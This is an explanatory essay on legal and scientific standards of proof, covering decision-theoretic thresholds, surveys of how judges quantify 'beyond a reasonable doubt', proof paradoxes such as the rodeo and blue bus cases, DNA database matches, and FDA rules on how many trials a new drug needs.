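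One reason to keep the list of standards short is that people struggle to tell even a few apart. Some courts have used a fourth, "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which was the wording in Frank Addington's commitment trial. In 1978 Judge Jack Weinstein asked the federal judges in his New York district to put percentages on all four. One of them placed the fourth standard at 90% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 85%, which reverses their legal order. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, concluded from this and a larger survey that adding more standards would only confuse the people who apply them.

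A sliding standard of proof would also require jurors to know facts that courts often keep from them. A defendant's criminal record affects the danger of a wrongful acquittal, and a mandatory sentence affects the harm of a wrongful conviction. Kaplan wanted to tell jurors about the sentence but not the record, because he feared that the record would lead them to convict an innocent person. The MIT notes call this inconsistent, since both facts belong in his calculation.

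Other defenses of a single criminal standard appeal to equal treatment and public confidence. If it were easier to convict people of sexual assault than of fraud, the public might regard sexual assault convictions as second-class. Ross takes this worry seriously but doesn't think it is decisive, because some countries already reserve juries for serious crimes without destroying trust in their other trials. He also doubts that the harm of a wrongful conviction relative to a wrongful acquittal is the same for every crime, since a wrongful £100 fine for stealing a chocolate bar is far less serious than a wrongful execution. These arguments allow for a few more standards but not a different one for every trial.

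### Deterrence and the chilling of harmless conduct

Kaplan's formula covers only what happens once the defendant is in court. Kaplow objects that the standard of proof also affects what people do beforehand. If courts require less evidence, people considering a harmful act face a greater risk of punishment, and some decide against it. But people considering something harmless also face a greater risk of being punished by mistake, which may discourage them too, an effect economists call chilling. For example, surgeons may turn away difficult patients, and companies may avoid aggressive but lawful competition.

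Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof depends on how many harmful and beneficial acts a small change in the standard would prevent, and on the harm or benefit of each. Suppose a slightly lower standard for illegal dumping would prevent 20 dumpings that each do $100,000 of net harm, but also 50 harmless discharges worth $10,000 each. Society would gain $2 million and lose $500,000, so it should lower the standard. Now suppose a lower standard for medical malpractice would prevent five careless operations that each do $50,000 of net harm, but would lead surgeons to turn away 100 patients who would each have gained $10,000 from treatment. Society would gain $250,000 and lose $1 million, so the standard should stay where it is or rise. Neither calculation uses the probability that a particular defendant did anything wrong. The best standard could therefore be much stricter or laxer than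 "more likely than not", and it need not correspond to any fixed probability.

Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and 1% of the investigations end in a wrongful conviction, so ten innocent people are convicted. A stricter standard cuts the rate to 0.8%, but it also weakens deterrence, and burglaries rise to 1,500. The city now wrongly convicts 12 people. Kaplow does not claim that this usually happens.

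One objection is that courts cannot get the figures they would need. No judge knows how many surgeons would turn patients away. Kaplow agrees that the information is hard to get, but he thinks judges need much the same information to apply the ordinary standard properly. The probability that a defendant committed a harmful act depends partly on how many harmful and harmless acts lead to court cases, which depends on how people respond to the law. Another objection is that lawmakers can deal with deterrence and chilling by changing the penalties or the number of inspectors, without changing the standard of proof. Kaplow thinks lawmakers should set all three together.

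Ross objects on moral grounds that the consequences of punishing people should matter only after a court has fairly decided that they deserve it. Blame, in his view, requires a belief that the person did it. A parent who knows that one of two children made a mess, but not which one, doesn't half-blame each of them. If courts convicted people on evidence too weak for the public to believe in their guilt, criminal justice would become a way of managing risk. This objection is a good reason to keep deterrence out of the criminal standard of proof, but it is weaker for a fine on a polluting company, where the law may be more concerned with preventing harm than with blaming anyone.

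Kaplow separates these cases from decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or permit a merger. Because the agency is deciding what to allow from now on, it can weigh likely benefits against likely harms, much as a doctor does. Some researchers have used this approach to calculate how strict drug trials should be.

### Whether scientists should set a bar at all

A jury has to give a verdict, but a scientist can often report how strong the evidence is and stop there. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this lets scientists avoid judging the consequences of mistakes. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it does not. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would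 be. People would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a polio vaccine contains no active virus, which matters both to a doctor treating a child and to a veterinarian treating a monkey. Suppose the vaccine has a 98% probability of being safe. If giving the monkey an unsafe vaccine would be ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, the veterinarian needs a probability of only 91% and can go ahead. If it would be a thousand times as bad for the child, the doctor needs 99.9% and should wait. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe would mislead the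 doctor. Forensic experts follow Jeffrey's advice when they give a likelihood ratio for a DNA match and leave the verdict to the jury.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. Jeffrey denied this, because people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a claim about how confident they are.

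Heather Douglas answered Jeffrey by looking at how scientists arrive at their figures. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she examined research on whether toxic chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. ("Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.) Pathologists examined slides of rat livers from one study three times over about a dozen years and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Someone had to decide how to count the doubtful slides. Calling them cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign could leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical.

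Suppose 50 rats receive the chemical, ten develop obvious tumors and another ten have doubtful ones. The tumor rate is 20% or 40%, depending on how the pathologists classify the doubtful slides, and so any probability calculated from it will also differ. If the pathologists consider the consequences of error when they classify the slides, those consequences affect the probability before the scientist reports it. In her later work, Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

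A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to report both figures. When they know that a choice affects the result, this would show regulators how much. But a large study involves many such choices, and scientists cannot work out the consequences of every combination. Jeffrey is right that a probability is more useful than a bare verdict to people with different stakes, but the probability may still reflect somebody's view of which mistakes are worse, as Douglas argues.

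### The numbers that judges and jurors use

Kaplan's formula produces a percentage, but courts instruct jurors in words. Researchers have asked judges and jurors what percentages they attach to those words. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in 1981, and 195 filled it out. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who answered at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers from both surveys and, for the later one, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied. It includes two lower standards that apply to the police, who need reasonable suspicion to stop and frisk someone and probable cause to make an arrest.

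| Standard | Federal judges, 1981 | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The averages for the three trial standards barely changed in three decades, and the criminal one is close to what Blackstone's ratio implies. However, small differences between answers imply large differences in how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. An answer one standard deviation below the criminal average, about 83%, implies that a wrongful conviction is about five times as bad, while an answer one standard deviation above, about 97%, implies that it is more than 30 times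 as bad. In McCauliff's survey, 21 of the 171 judges who put a figure on reasonable doubt chose 100%, although the law does not demand certainty.

Judges do not seem to change the standard of proof from crime to crime. Around 1970, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked about 400 judges how probable guilt would have to be before they convicted someone of each of 14 crimes, including murder and forgery. The judges' answers differed only slightly between crimes.

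An appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on that study in 2004. A woman had identified a boy as one of the people who robbed her, and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. No other evidence connected him to the robbery. The court overturned the finding of guilt, noting that very few judges would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called attempts to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". His objection was fair in this case, because a witness's confidence is not the same as the probability that the witness is right.

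Jurors separate the standards less clearly than judges do. Simon and Mahan also questioned 69 jurors in Illinois, who on average put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 79% and preponderance at 73%, compared with 89% and 61% for the judges. In a 1996 experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the criminal standard at only 61%. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, cite experiments in which the same person might take "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean anything from about 50% to over 90%.

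What people say about a phrase in such surveys may differ from how they decide a case. In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested verdicts directly by giving students civil cases to decide and varying the standard of proof. When the researchers defined the three standards in the usual legal language, the choice of standard did not affect the verdicts. When they defined them as 51%, 71% and 91%, the students found for the plaintiff less often as the percentage rose. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro's 1990 review of this research, reports that combining legal wording with a percentage had the same effect, although it had not in the 1985 experiment.

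If these results hold for real juries, lawmakers who want a 75% threshold would do better to state the number than to ask for "clear and convincing" evidence. The judges in Simon's research almost unanimously rejected stating the threshold as a number, in both civil and criminal trials. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that jurors who hear that the law tolerates a stated risk of convicting an innocent person may become more willing to take that risk.

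## Testing whether a high probability is enough for a verdict

Under Kaplan's formula, a court rules against a defendant once the probability that he did it passes a threshold. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in which this seems unfair. A rodeo's organizers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. The rodeo issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid and who climbed the fence. The organizers pick one spectator and sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, so he more likely than not owes the money, but most people who consider the case still think he should win.

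One reason is that the evidence isn't specific to him. The organizers could use it against all 1,000 spectators, win every case, and collect a second payment from 499 people who had already paid. A larger majority doesn't remove the problem. Charles Nesson, a legal scholar, imagined 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 of whom kill a guard. In a later version of his example, 99 of 100 prisoners do it, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one on that figure alone.

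In the best-known version of this "proof paradox," which Laurence Tribe described in 1971, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind. The Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town, the Red Bus Company owns the rest, and there is no other evidence. If courts accepted the 80% figure as proof, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus and the Red Bus Company would pay for none.

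Tribe's example is loosely based on a real lawsuit. Late on February 6, 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. Only one company, Rapid Transit, had a franchise to run buses along that street. The state's highest court ruled against her in 1945 because a private or chartered bus could have been responsible. The court conceded that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim. Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, points out that nobody in the case offered statistics.

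### Equal probabilities, different verdicts

The psychologist Gary Wells showed in 1992 that people can think a defendant probably caused a harm and still not find it liable. His participants judged a lawsuit by Mrs. Prob, a color-blind woman whose dog was killed by a bus on a county road. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic. Others learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%, but only 8.2% of the first group found the Blue Bus Company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

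Wells found the same pattern with tire tracks. In one version, reproduced in Tripp's *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (2010), an official compares the tracks with ten buses from each company and finds that they match eight blue buses and two grey ones. In another, the official says that his matching technique is right 80% of the time and that he believes a blue bus was responsible. Participants again put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80% in both versions, but they tended to find the blue bus company liable only in the second.

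Wells suggested that people rely on evidence only if ruling the other way would mean rejecting it. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's log was wrong, but the traffic figures are still correct. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested this explanation and several others. According to Tripp, the results contradicted it. The study also found that people accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a witness's, so the effect was not simply a preference for human testimony. The best-supported explanation was that people hesitate when they can easily imagine a grey bus at the scene, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

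The experiments show how people decide but don't establish how courts should. A court that relied on an attendant who is wrong a fifth of the time would make as many mistakes as one that relied on traffic figures that point to the wrong company a fifth of the time. Someone who thinks only probability matters can therefore call the preference for the attendant's testimony a bias.

### Claims with more than one element

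Cohen raised a second problem, which arises even without statistical evidence. Suppose a builder must prove both that a customer agreed to a price and that he finished the work. If the evidence makes each element 70% likely and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The builder wins if the judge assesses each element separately but loses if the judge assesses the claim as a whole. With a third independent element at 70%, the probability falls to 34%.

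Courts traditionally treat a claim as proved once the claimant has proved each element, so this "conjunction problem" seems to show that legal proof doesn't follow the rules of probability. Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that the elements are independent. If both elements depend on the builder's word, and he is either telling the truth about both or lying about both, the probability of the whole claim is 70%. Depending on how the elements are related, it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

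Some defenders and some critics of probability recommend judging the whole claim at once on all the evidence. This is consistent, but the builder then loses if the elements of the claim really are independent. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed measuring support with likelihood ratios instead, because several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak showed in reply that the ratio for a combined claim can still be lower than the ratios for its parts.

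### A DNA match with no other evidence

Courts face something close to the rodeo case when police find a suspect by running DNA from an old crime through a database, because the match may be the only evidence. Suppose one person in ten million has the profile and any of 20 million people could have left the DNA. About two innocent people would then match, in addition to the culprit. Without other evidence, the probability that the defendant left the DNA is only about one in three. The defendant's chance of being innocent is therefore not one in ten million.

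Modern DNA profiles can be far rarer. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), a state appeals court considered a match that would occur by chance once in a quintillion (10^18). It said such a match is enough for a conviction if the DNA's location, quantity and type are "inconsistent with casual contact". That condition is important because the probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match, and someone can leave DNA in a room without committing a crime there.

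A good account of proof should explain why the rodeo organizers lose without also forbidding convictions on evidence as strong as this.

### Whether innocence would have changed the evidence

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that proof should be sensitive, meaning that if the defendant were innocent, the court would not have found against him. Statistics about a crowd usually fail this test. Ross uses a version of the rodeo case in which only 300 of the 1,000 people paid. If the defendant had paid too, the total would have been 301, and the case against him would have been practically as strong. (In Cohen's version one more payment would bring the total to exactly half, but that is an accident of his numbers.)

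Enoch and his colleagues care about sensitivity because it affects incentives. A person at the rodeo gate who knows that the statistics will count against him either way has less reason to pay. DNA evidence usually passes their test, since if a man had not left blood at the scene, his DNA would almost certainly not have matched the sample. Ross doubts that the incentives matter much in practice, because cases like these are too rare to influence how a bus company behaves.

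Michael Pardo and Duncan Pritchard have defended another account, on which a verdict must be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. The organizers lose because their defendant could easily have been one of the people who paid. The account gives no clear answer about DNA. A chance match is extremely improbable, but so is winning a lottery, and philosophers often say a lottery win could easily happen because only a few balls would need to fall differently. Safety cannot explain why Betty Smith lost. Gardiner says her evidence was safe, since no ordinary turn of events would have put another company's bus on that street.

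Both requirements seem too strict if courts apply them to individual verdicts. Suppose several honest witnesses all mistake an innocent man for a robber, and the police and lawyers do their jobs well. The jury may be right to convict on that evidence, even though a false verdict cannot be sensitive or safe. Defenders of the requirements can instead ask whether a type of evidence tends to produce sensitive or safe verdicts, but they must then say how strong the tendency has to be and what counts as the same type of evidence.

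The philosopher Martin Smith avoids this problem by asking whether a mistake would call for a special explanation. If an eyewitness says she watched a man steal the money and he turns out to be innocent, people want to know what went wrong. If a red bus turns out to have hit Mrs. Brown, there is nothing to explain, because red buses were on the road. Smith treats a DNA match found through a database like the statistics in the rodeo case, so he thinks it is not enough to convict. Ross objects that a psychologist who knows how often eyewitnesses are wrong may not think their mistakes need explaining either.

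### Ruling out the ordinary ways of being innocent

Gardiner starts from an account of knowledge. A father at the zoo knows that a striped animal is a zebra if he can tell it from an okapi and the other animals a zoo might keep, even if he can't rule out a mule in disguise. Similarly, a party in court must rule out the realistic ways in which its claim could be false, and a higher standard of proof requires it to rule out more remote ones.

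Suppose a woman claims that a man made an agreement with her. To meet the civil standard, she has to address ordinary possibilities, such as that she misunderstood him, and a signed contract does this. To meet the clear and convincing standard, she must also address the possibility that she forged the signature, perhaps with testimony from his secretary that he planned to sign that morning. To prove her claim beyond a reasonable doubt, she must also show that the secretary isn't conspiring with her, and a notary's record of the signing might be enough. None of these standards requires her to rule out far-fetched possibilities, such as the whole city plotting against him.

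The rodeo organizers lose on this account because the figures don't rule out the most ordinary innocent explanation for any spectator's presence, which is that the spectator paid. A DNA match makes it hard to believe that somebody else left the blood, but not that the defendant left it innocently or that the laboratory switched two samples. If those possibilities were realistic, prosecutors would need other evidence to rule them out. The account also explains why police who plant drugs in a few cases weaken many others. Once officers do this often enough, even an honest officer's testimony no longer rules out planted evidence beyond reasonable doubt.

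Gardiner leaves open what makes a possibility remote. She holds that someone with one of 500 lottery tickets doesn't know that it will lose, because the possibility of winning is relevant however unlikely it is. It is then unclear why a court may ignore the possibility that a DNA match is due to chance. If the reason is that chance matches are rare, her account depends on probability after all.

### Comparing the two sides' explanations

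Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence, a view they call relative plausibility. Jurors consider how simple and coherent each explanation is and how much of the evidence it covers. The standard of proof determines how much better the winning explanation must be. "He climbed the fence" and "he paid" explain the rodeo's figures equally well, so the organizers, who have the burden of proof, lose. In the DNA case, "he left the blood" explains the match much better than coincidence does. The defendant needs a better explanation, such as having cut his hand while working in the house the week before.

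Lazic (2026) argues in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* that the relative plausibility theory is compatible with probability. If judgments of plausibility meet a few conditions, such as not depending on the order in which jurors hear the evidence, comparing two explanations amounts to comparing their probabilities. This can also account for a preference for simpler explanations. If the prosecution says that one man committed a murder and the defense blames six unconnected people, jurors can give the defense's explanation a lower probability because it assumes more. But in the rodeo case, the odds are 501 to 499 in the organizers' favor, so they would win on Lazic's account, even though relative plausibility was supposed to prevent that.

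Comparing stories can also be too generous to claimants. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* gives the example of a claimant's story with a probability of 40% and a defendant's with 30%. The claimant's story is more probable than the defendant's but still probably false, so she should lose. The law also allows defendants to attack the claimant's story without offering their own.

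The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed comparing the probability of the claim with the probability of each of the defendant's possible stories separately. The builder's full claim has a probability of 49%. There is a 21% chance that the customer agreed but the builder never finished, a 21% chance that the builder finished but the customer never agreed, and a 9% chance that neither element is true. The builder wins because 49% is higher than each alternative. Urbaniak objects that the customer can say that the claim is false in some way, which has a probability of 51%. The method gives a stranger result if each element is only 60% likely. The full claim then has a probability of 36%, which still exceeds the alternatives' 24%, 24% and 16%, so the builder wins, although he would lose if the court asked whether his claim was more likely than not.

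Cheng's approach also suggests that the figures in the rodeo case are no evidence against the spectator. The organizers would have essentially the same figures whether or not he paid, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A DNA match has a very high ratio and would be enough for a verdict. But Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio for statistics like the rodeo figures can be well above 1 on plausible assumptions, and Marcello Di Bello argues that it is unknown.

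The likelihood ratio also explains only half of Wells's results. The traffic figures have a ratio of 1 on Cheng's reasoning, and the attendant's log has a ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). But the tracks, which matched eight of ten blue buses and two of ten grey ones, also have a ratio of 4, and most participants still refused to find the company liable on that evidence. A court that looked only at the ratio would make a worse mistake with DNA, because it could convict the man who had only a one-in-three chance of having left the blood.

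### Accepting the statistics or asking for more

Perhaps the organizers should win. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that trials exist mainly to find out what happened, and that refusing accurate evidence hurts victims. A court that always ruled against the Blue Bus Company would be right in 80% of cases like Mrs. Brown's, compared with 20% for a court that always ruled for it. Krauss also asks why a verdict should require knowledge. American jury instructions for civil cases require only that her claim be more likely true than not, even if philosophers are right that nobody can know from statistics alone who hit her.

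Courts already rely on statistics in some cases. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let market shares determine liability for a drug that had caused cancer, because nobody could tell which company had made the doses a particular patient took. British courts allowed workers with asbestos diseases to recover damages from negligent employers, although they couldn't show whose asbestos had made them ill. Ross defends the asbestos rulings by arguing that all the employers had behaved badly and that luck largely determined which of them caused a given illness. This argument doesn't apply to the rodeo organizers' case, because 499 of the people they might sue did nothing wrong.

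Ross also changes the bus case to show that several statistics together can be convincing. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on the route. Tire marks at the scene come from a brand used on 90% of its buses and 5% of its rival's, and a hubcap found on the road is a type used on 96% of its buses and 2% of its rival's. If the tires and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was the Blue Bus Company's are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592, to 1. All the evidence is still statistical, but it is hard to see why the company shouldn't pay.

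One can defend probability more cautiously by accepting that the organizers should lose but denying that the probability is above 50%. David Kaye argued that a court should be suspicious of a claimant who offers only a statistic, and should lower its estimate accordingly. Dale Nance would also have claimants lose if they fail to produce evidence that a court would reasonably expect. Both replies work well against a claimant like Mrs. Brown if she never tried to find out which buses were nearby. They work less well for the rodeo and the prison yard, where we are told to assume that there is no more evidence to find. In a DNA case, both replies would lead a judge to ask whether the police had checked where the defendant was living at the time.

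Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, would convict only if it is rational to believe that the defendant is guilty, on a theory that requires such a belief to be stable as well as probable. The 50.1% probability is very unstable, since one witness whose account is twice as likely if the man paid would reduce it to 33%. The same witness would barely affect a one-in-a-quintillion DNA match. But stability can't be the whole explanation, because people still resist convicting one of the 100 prisoners after learning that no further evidence will appear.

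Lawmakers could also restrict the use of bare statistics without deciding whether a high probability is enough for a verdict. Ross notes that a legal system may exclude some kinds of evidence for policy reasons while still treating proof as a matter of probability.

### What to check besides the number

The asbestos cases and the tire marks count against a general ban on statistical proof. But before accepting a statistic, a court should check that it applies to the claim in dispute. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) describes a town where people with earlier burglary convictions commit 80% of the burglaries but make up 1% of the population. An earlier conviction then seems to multiply the odds of guilt by about 80. If a footprint had already made a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, his record would raise this to about 99%.

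The 80% describes burglaries in general, but the court is trying a particular one. If the burglar picked a sophisticated lock in a rich neighborhood during the day, the usual offenders may be much less likely to have done it. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how strongly the record counts against this suspect. The general rate may be the best available estimate when nothing else distinguishes the burglary, but a court usually knows when, where and how a burglary happened and can ask for figures about similar ones. The general rate is more useful at a bail hearing, where the judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit any offense, not whether he committed a particular one.

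The court should also look for sources of error not included in the number. Suppose the probability of a chance DNA match is one in ten billion, but the laboratory mixes up one sample in 10,000. A mix-up is then a million times more likely than a chance match, so a rarer DNA profile would hardly make the result more reliable. Having a second laboratory test a fresh sample would help much more.

Finally, the court should ask what better evidence the party could have obtained. If Mrs. Brown never asked the bus companies for their drivers' schedules, a judge has good reason to rule against her even at a probability of 80%. If she asked and the companies had kept no records, the judge has much less reason to hold the missing evidence against her.

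## Setting the bar for approving a new drug

A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug until the company has run the right experiment, and can tell the company beforehand what that experiment should look like. Judges, by contrast, usually have to decide a case on whatever evidence the two sides bring. In the United States, Congress requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have "substantial evidence" that a drug works before approving it, and the company has the burden of proof. The FDA must also find the drug safe for its intended use, which means deciding whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

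### Which studies count, and whether they are enough

Section 505(d) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The FDA therefore asks first whether each study is adequate and well-controlled, and then whether the studies that pass are enough to support the conclusion. Courts similarly decide whether to admit an expert's testimony before asking whether a reasonable jury could find for the claimant.

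Patients can get better, or seem to, for reasons other than the drug. Some recover anyway, some improve because they believe they are getting treatment, and doctors who expect an improvement tend to see one. FDA regulations therefore call for a comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments (usually at random), a reliable measure of how each patient responds, and a suitable analysis. They also call for steps against bias, such as blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug.

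Even a well-designed trial may not count if problems arise while it is running. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency's latest draft advice to companies, includes two examples of randomized, placebo-controlled trials that might not count. In one, so many patients drop out that the missing data could bias the results. In the other, an effect of the drug reveals who is taking it, and the main outcome is how far patients can walk in six minutes, which may depend on how hard they try.

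A jury never hears an excluded expert, but the FDA's reviewers still consider studies that fail this test, along with all other relevant information, including results that conflict with the company's claim. A small early study that could never establish effectiveness by itself can still serve as confirmatory evidence, meaning further evidence that supports a single adequate trial.

### From two trials toward one

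American law required accurate drug labels from 1906 and evidence of safety from 1938, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until Congress amended the law in 1962. The amendment referred to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA generally took this to mean at least two. A second trial would show whether the first result was a fluke. In the 1990s the agency increasingly accepted single studies of treatments for rare or fatal diseases because companies struggled to find enough patients, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

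In 1997, Congress wrote into the statute that the FDA may treat one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence as substantial evidence if it decides, based on the relevant science, that they are enough. The FDA published guidance with examples in 1998 and a draft revision in 2019. Under a separate 2023 draft, which dealt only with single trials, the more persuasive a trial was, the less confirmatory evidence it might need. AgencyIQ's *In marked shift, the FDA is increasingly tolerant of single pivotal trials* lists some of the sources of confirmatory evidence that draft allowed, including data from ordinary medical care and detailed records of patients who received a drug before its approval.

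In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for vaccines and other biological products, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* subtitled "Ending the Two-Trial Dogma". They wrote that one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the agency's "default position". European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* pointed out that they published the article in place of an official policy document. The article set out for companies what two senior officials intended. It was not FDA guidance and could not amend the statute, although many people took it as a formal change of policy. Both men had left their posts by late July.

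The FDA published its official revised draft on June 24. It removed the 2019 version's discussion of one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two, which the agency thought might have caused confusion. The statute always requires a company with one adequate trial to provide confirmatory evidence as well. *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, interprets the draft as making the single-trial route the default. The 2019 draft described two trials as more convincing than one, but the revised draft says only that companies "may opt" to run more than one and that FDA staff may recommend it.

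The draft is not in force. In late August the FDA still listed it as "Not for implementation". Comments closed on September 22, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. Until it does, the 1998 guidance remains in place. Even a final version would not bind the FDA or companies, and companies could use another approach if it satisfied the statute.

### How many successful drugs would be useless

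A trial's significance level is the chance, fixed in advance, that a drug with no effect will count as a success. Drug trials commonly use a one-sided level of 2.5%. A trial's power is the chance that a drug with a worthwhile effect will succeed, and companies often aim for 90%. The probability that a successful drug works depends on both figures and on the share of drugs entering trials that work, just as the share of guilty defendants mattered in the blood-type example.

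The table follows 1,000 candidate drugs through trials with 90% power and a significance level of 0.025. It assumes that each drug either works or is useless, and that the results of the two trials are independent.

| Candidates that work | Successful trials required | Working drugs that succeed | Useless drugs that succeed | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One | 90 of 100 | 22.5 of 900 | 20% |
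| 10% | Two | 81 of 100 | 0.6 of 900 | 0.7% |
| 50% | One | 450 of 500 | 12.5 of 500 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 of 500 | 0.3 of 500 | 0.08% |

One successful trial has a likelihood ratio of 36, because a working drug succeeds 90% of the time and an ineffective one 2.5% of the time. If a drug starts with a one-in-ten chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, a success raises the odds to 4 to 1, so one success in five is false. A second success multiplies the odds by 36 again. But requiring two successes rejects more working drugs, since 19 in 100 fail at least one of two trials, compared with ten in 100 that fail a single trial. Patients also wait longer for the drugs that pass.

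A company could get the same protection against chance from one larger trial. The probability that a useless drug passes two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. By the usual sample-size formula, a single trial with that significance level and 90% power needs about 1.9 times as many patients as an ordinary one, slightly fewer than two ordinary trials. It would also miss 10% of working drugs instead of 19%. If chance were the only source of error, there would be little reason to insist on two trials.

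But trials can go wrong in other ways. Suppose one useless drug in 20 looks effective whenever researchers use a certain flawed outcome measure. Of the 900 useless drugs, 45 would pass a trial that used it, and the same 45 would pass an identical second trial. More than a third of the drugs that passed both would then be useless. A single giant trial with the same flaw would do no better. If the second trial used a sounder measure, only about one of the 45 would pass. The FDA notes in its draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than exact copies because an unrecognized flaw is less likely to affect both.

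### What the June 2026 draft asks for

Under the draft, the strength of the evidence depends on a trial's design, conduct, analysis and results, and on what else the company has learned about the drug. The FDA doesn't score these factors or give a formula for combining them. A drug that beats a placebo or an existing treatment in a randomized trial generally has strong evidence behind it. Trials that only try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one are harder to interpret, because two drugs can also have similar results when neither works. A comparison with people outside the trial, such as earlier patients, often has a high potential for bias. It can still support a drug if doctors know the normal course of the disease well, the two groups are very similar, and the effect is too large for bias to explain fully.

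The result must also matter to patients. A very large trial can detect an effect too small to be worth having, although even a small effect may be worthwhile if it prevents deaths. The FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, and wants scientific justification for any surrogate, a measure that only predicts such benefits. It also looks at other trials of the drug. A well-run trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can cast doubt on a positive one unless the company has a compelling explanation for the difference.

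If a company has only one adequate trial, that trial will generally need to be either highly persuasive or backed by strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other adequate trials on a related question. For example, a company whose drug is already approved for a cancer that has resisted other treatments may want to sell it as a first treatment for the same cancer. The earlier trials can then support a single new one. Trials of similar drugs can also help, particularly if several drugs in the class work by the same mechanism.

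If a company has only early studies as confirmatory evidence, its main trial must be highly persuasive. The FDA typically expects such a trial to include a broad range of patients at several sites, with enough of them in the United States, and to measure something like death or irreversible harm. Other outcomes should show a similar benefit, as when a heart drug reduces both heart attacks and strokes. The result should also hold across most groups of patients and under reasonable changes to the assumptions behind the analysis. After a well-run trial shows a substantial fall in deaths, a second might be unethical because some patients would have to go without the drug.

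The FDA still says that the strength of the trial will affect how strong the confirmatory evidence must be, so the new draft differs less from the "sliding scale" of the 2023 draft than Latham & Watkins's contrast between the two suggests. The new draft does add a minimum. Outside the cases where the FDA allows extra flexibility, a moderately convincing trial combined with moderately convincing confirmatory evidence will generally not be enough.

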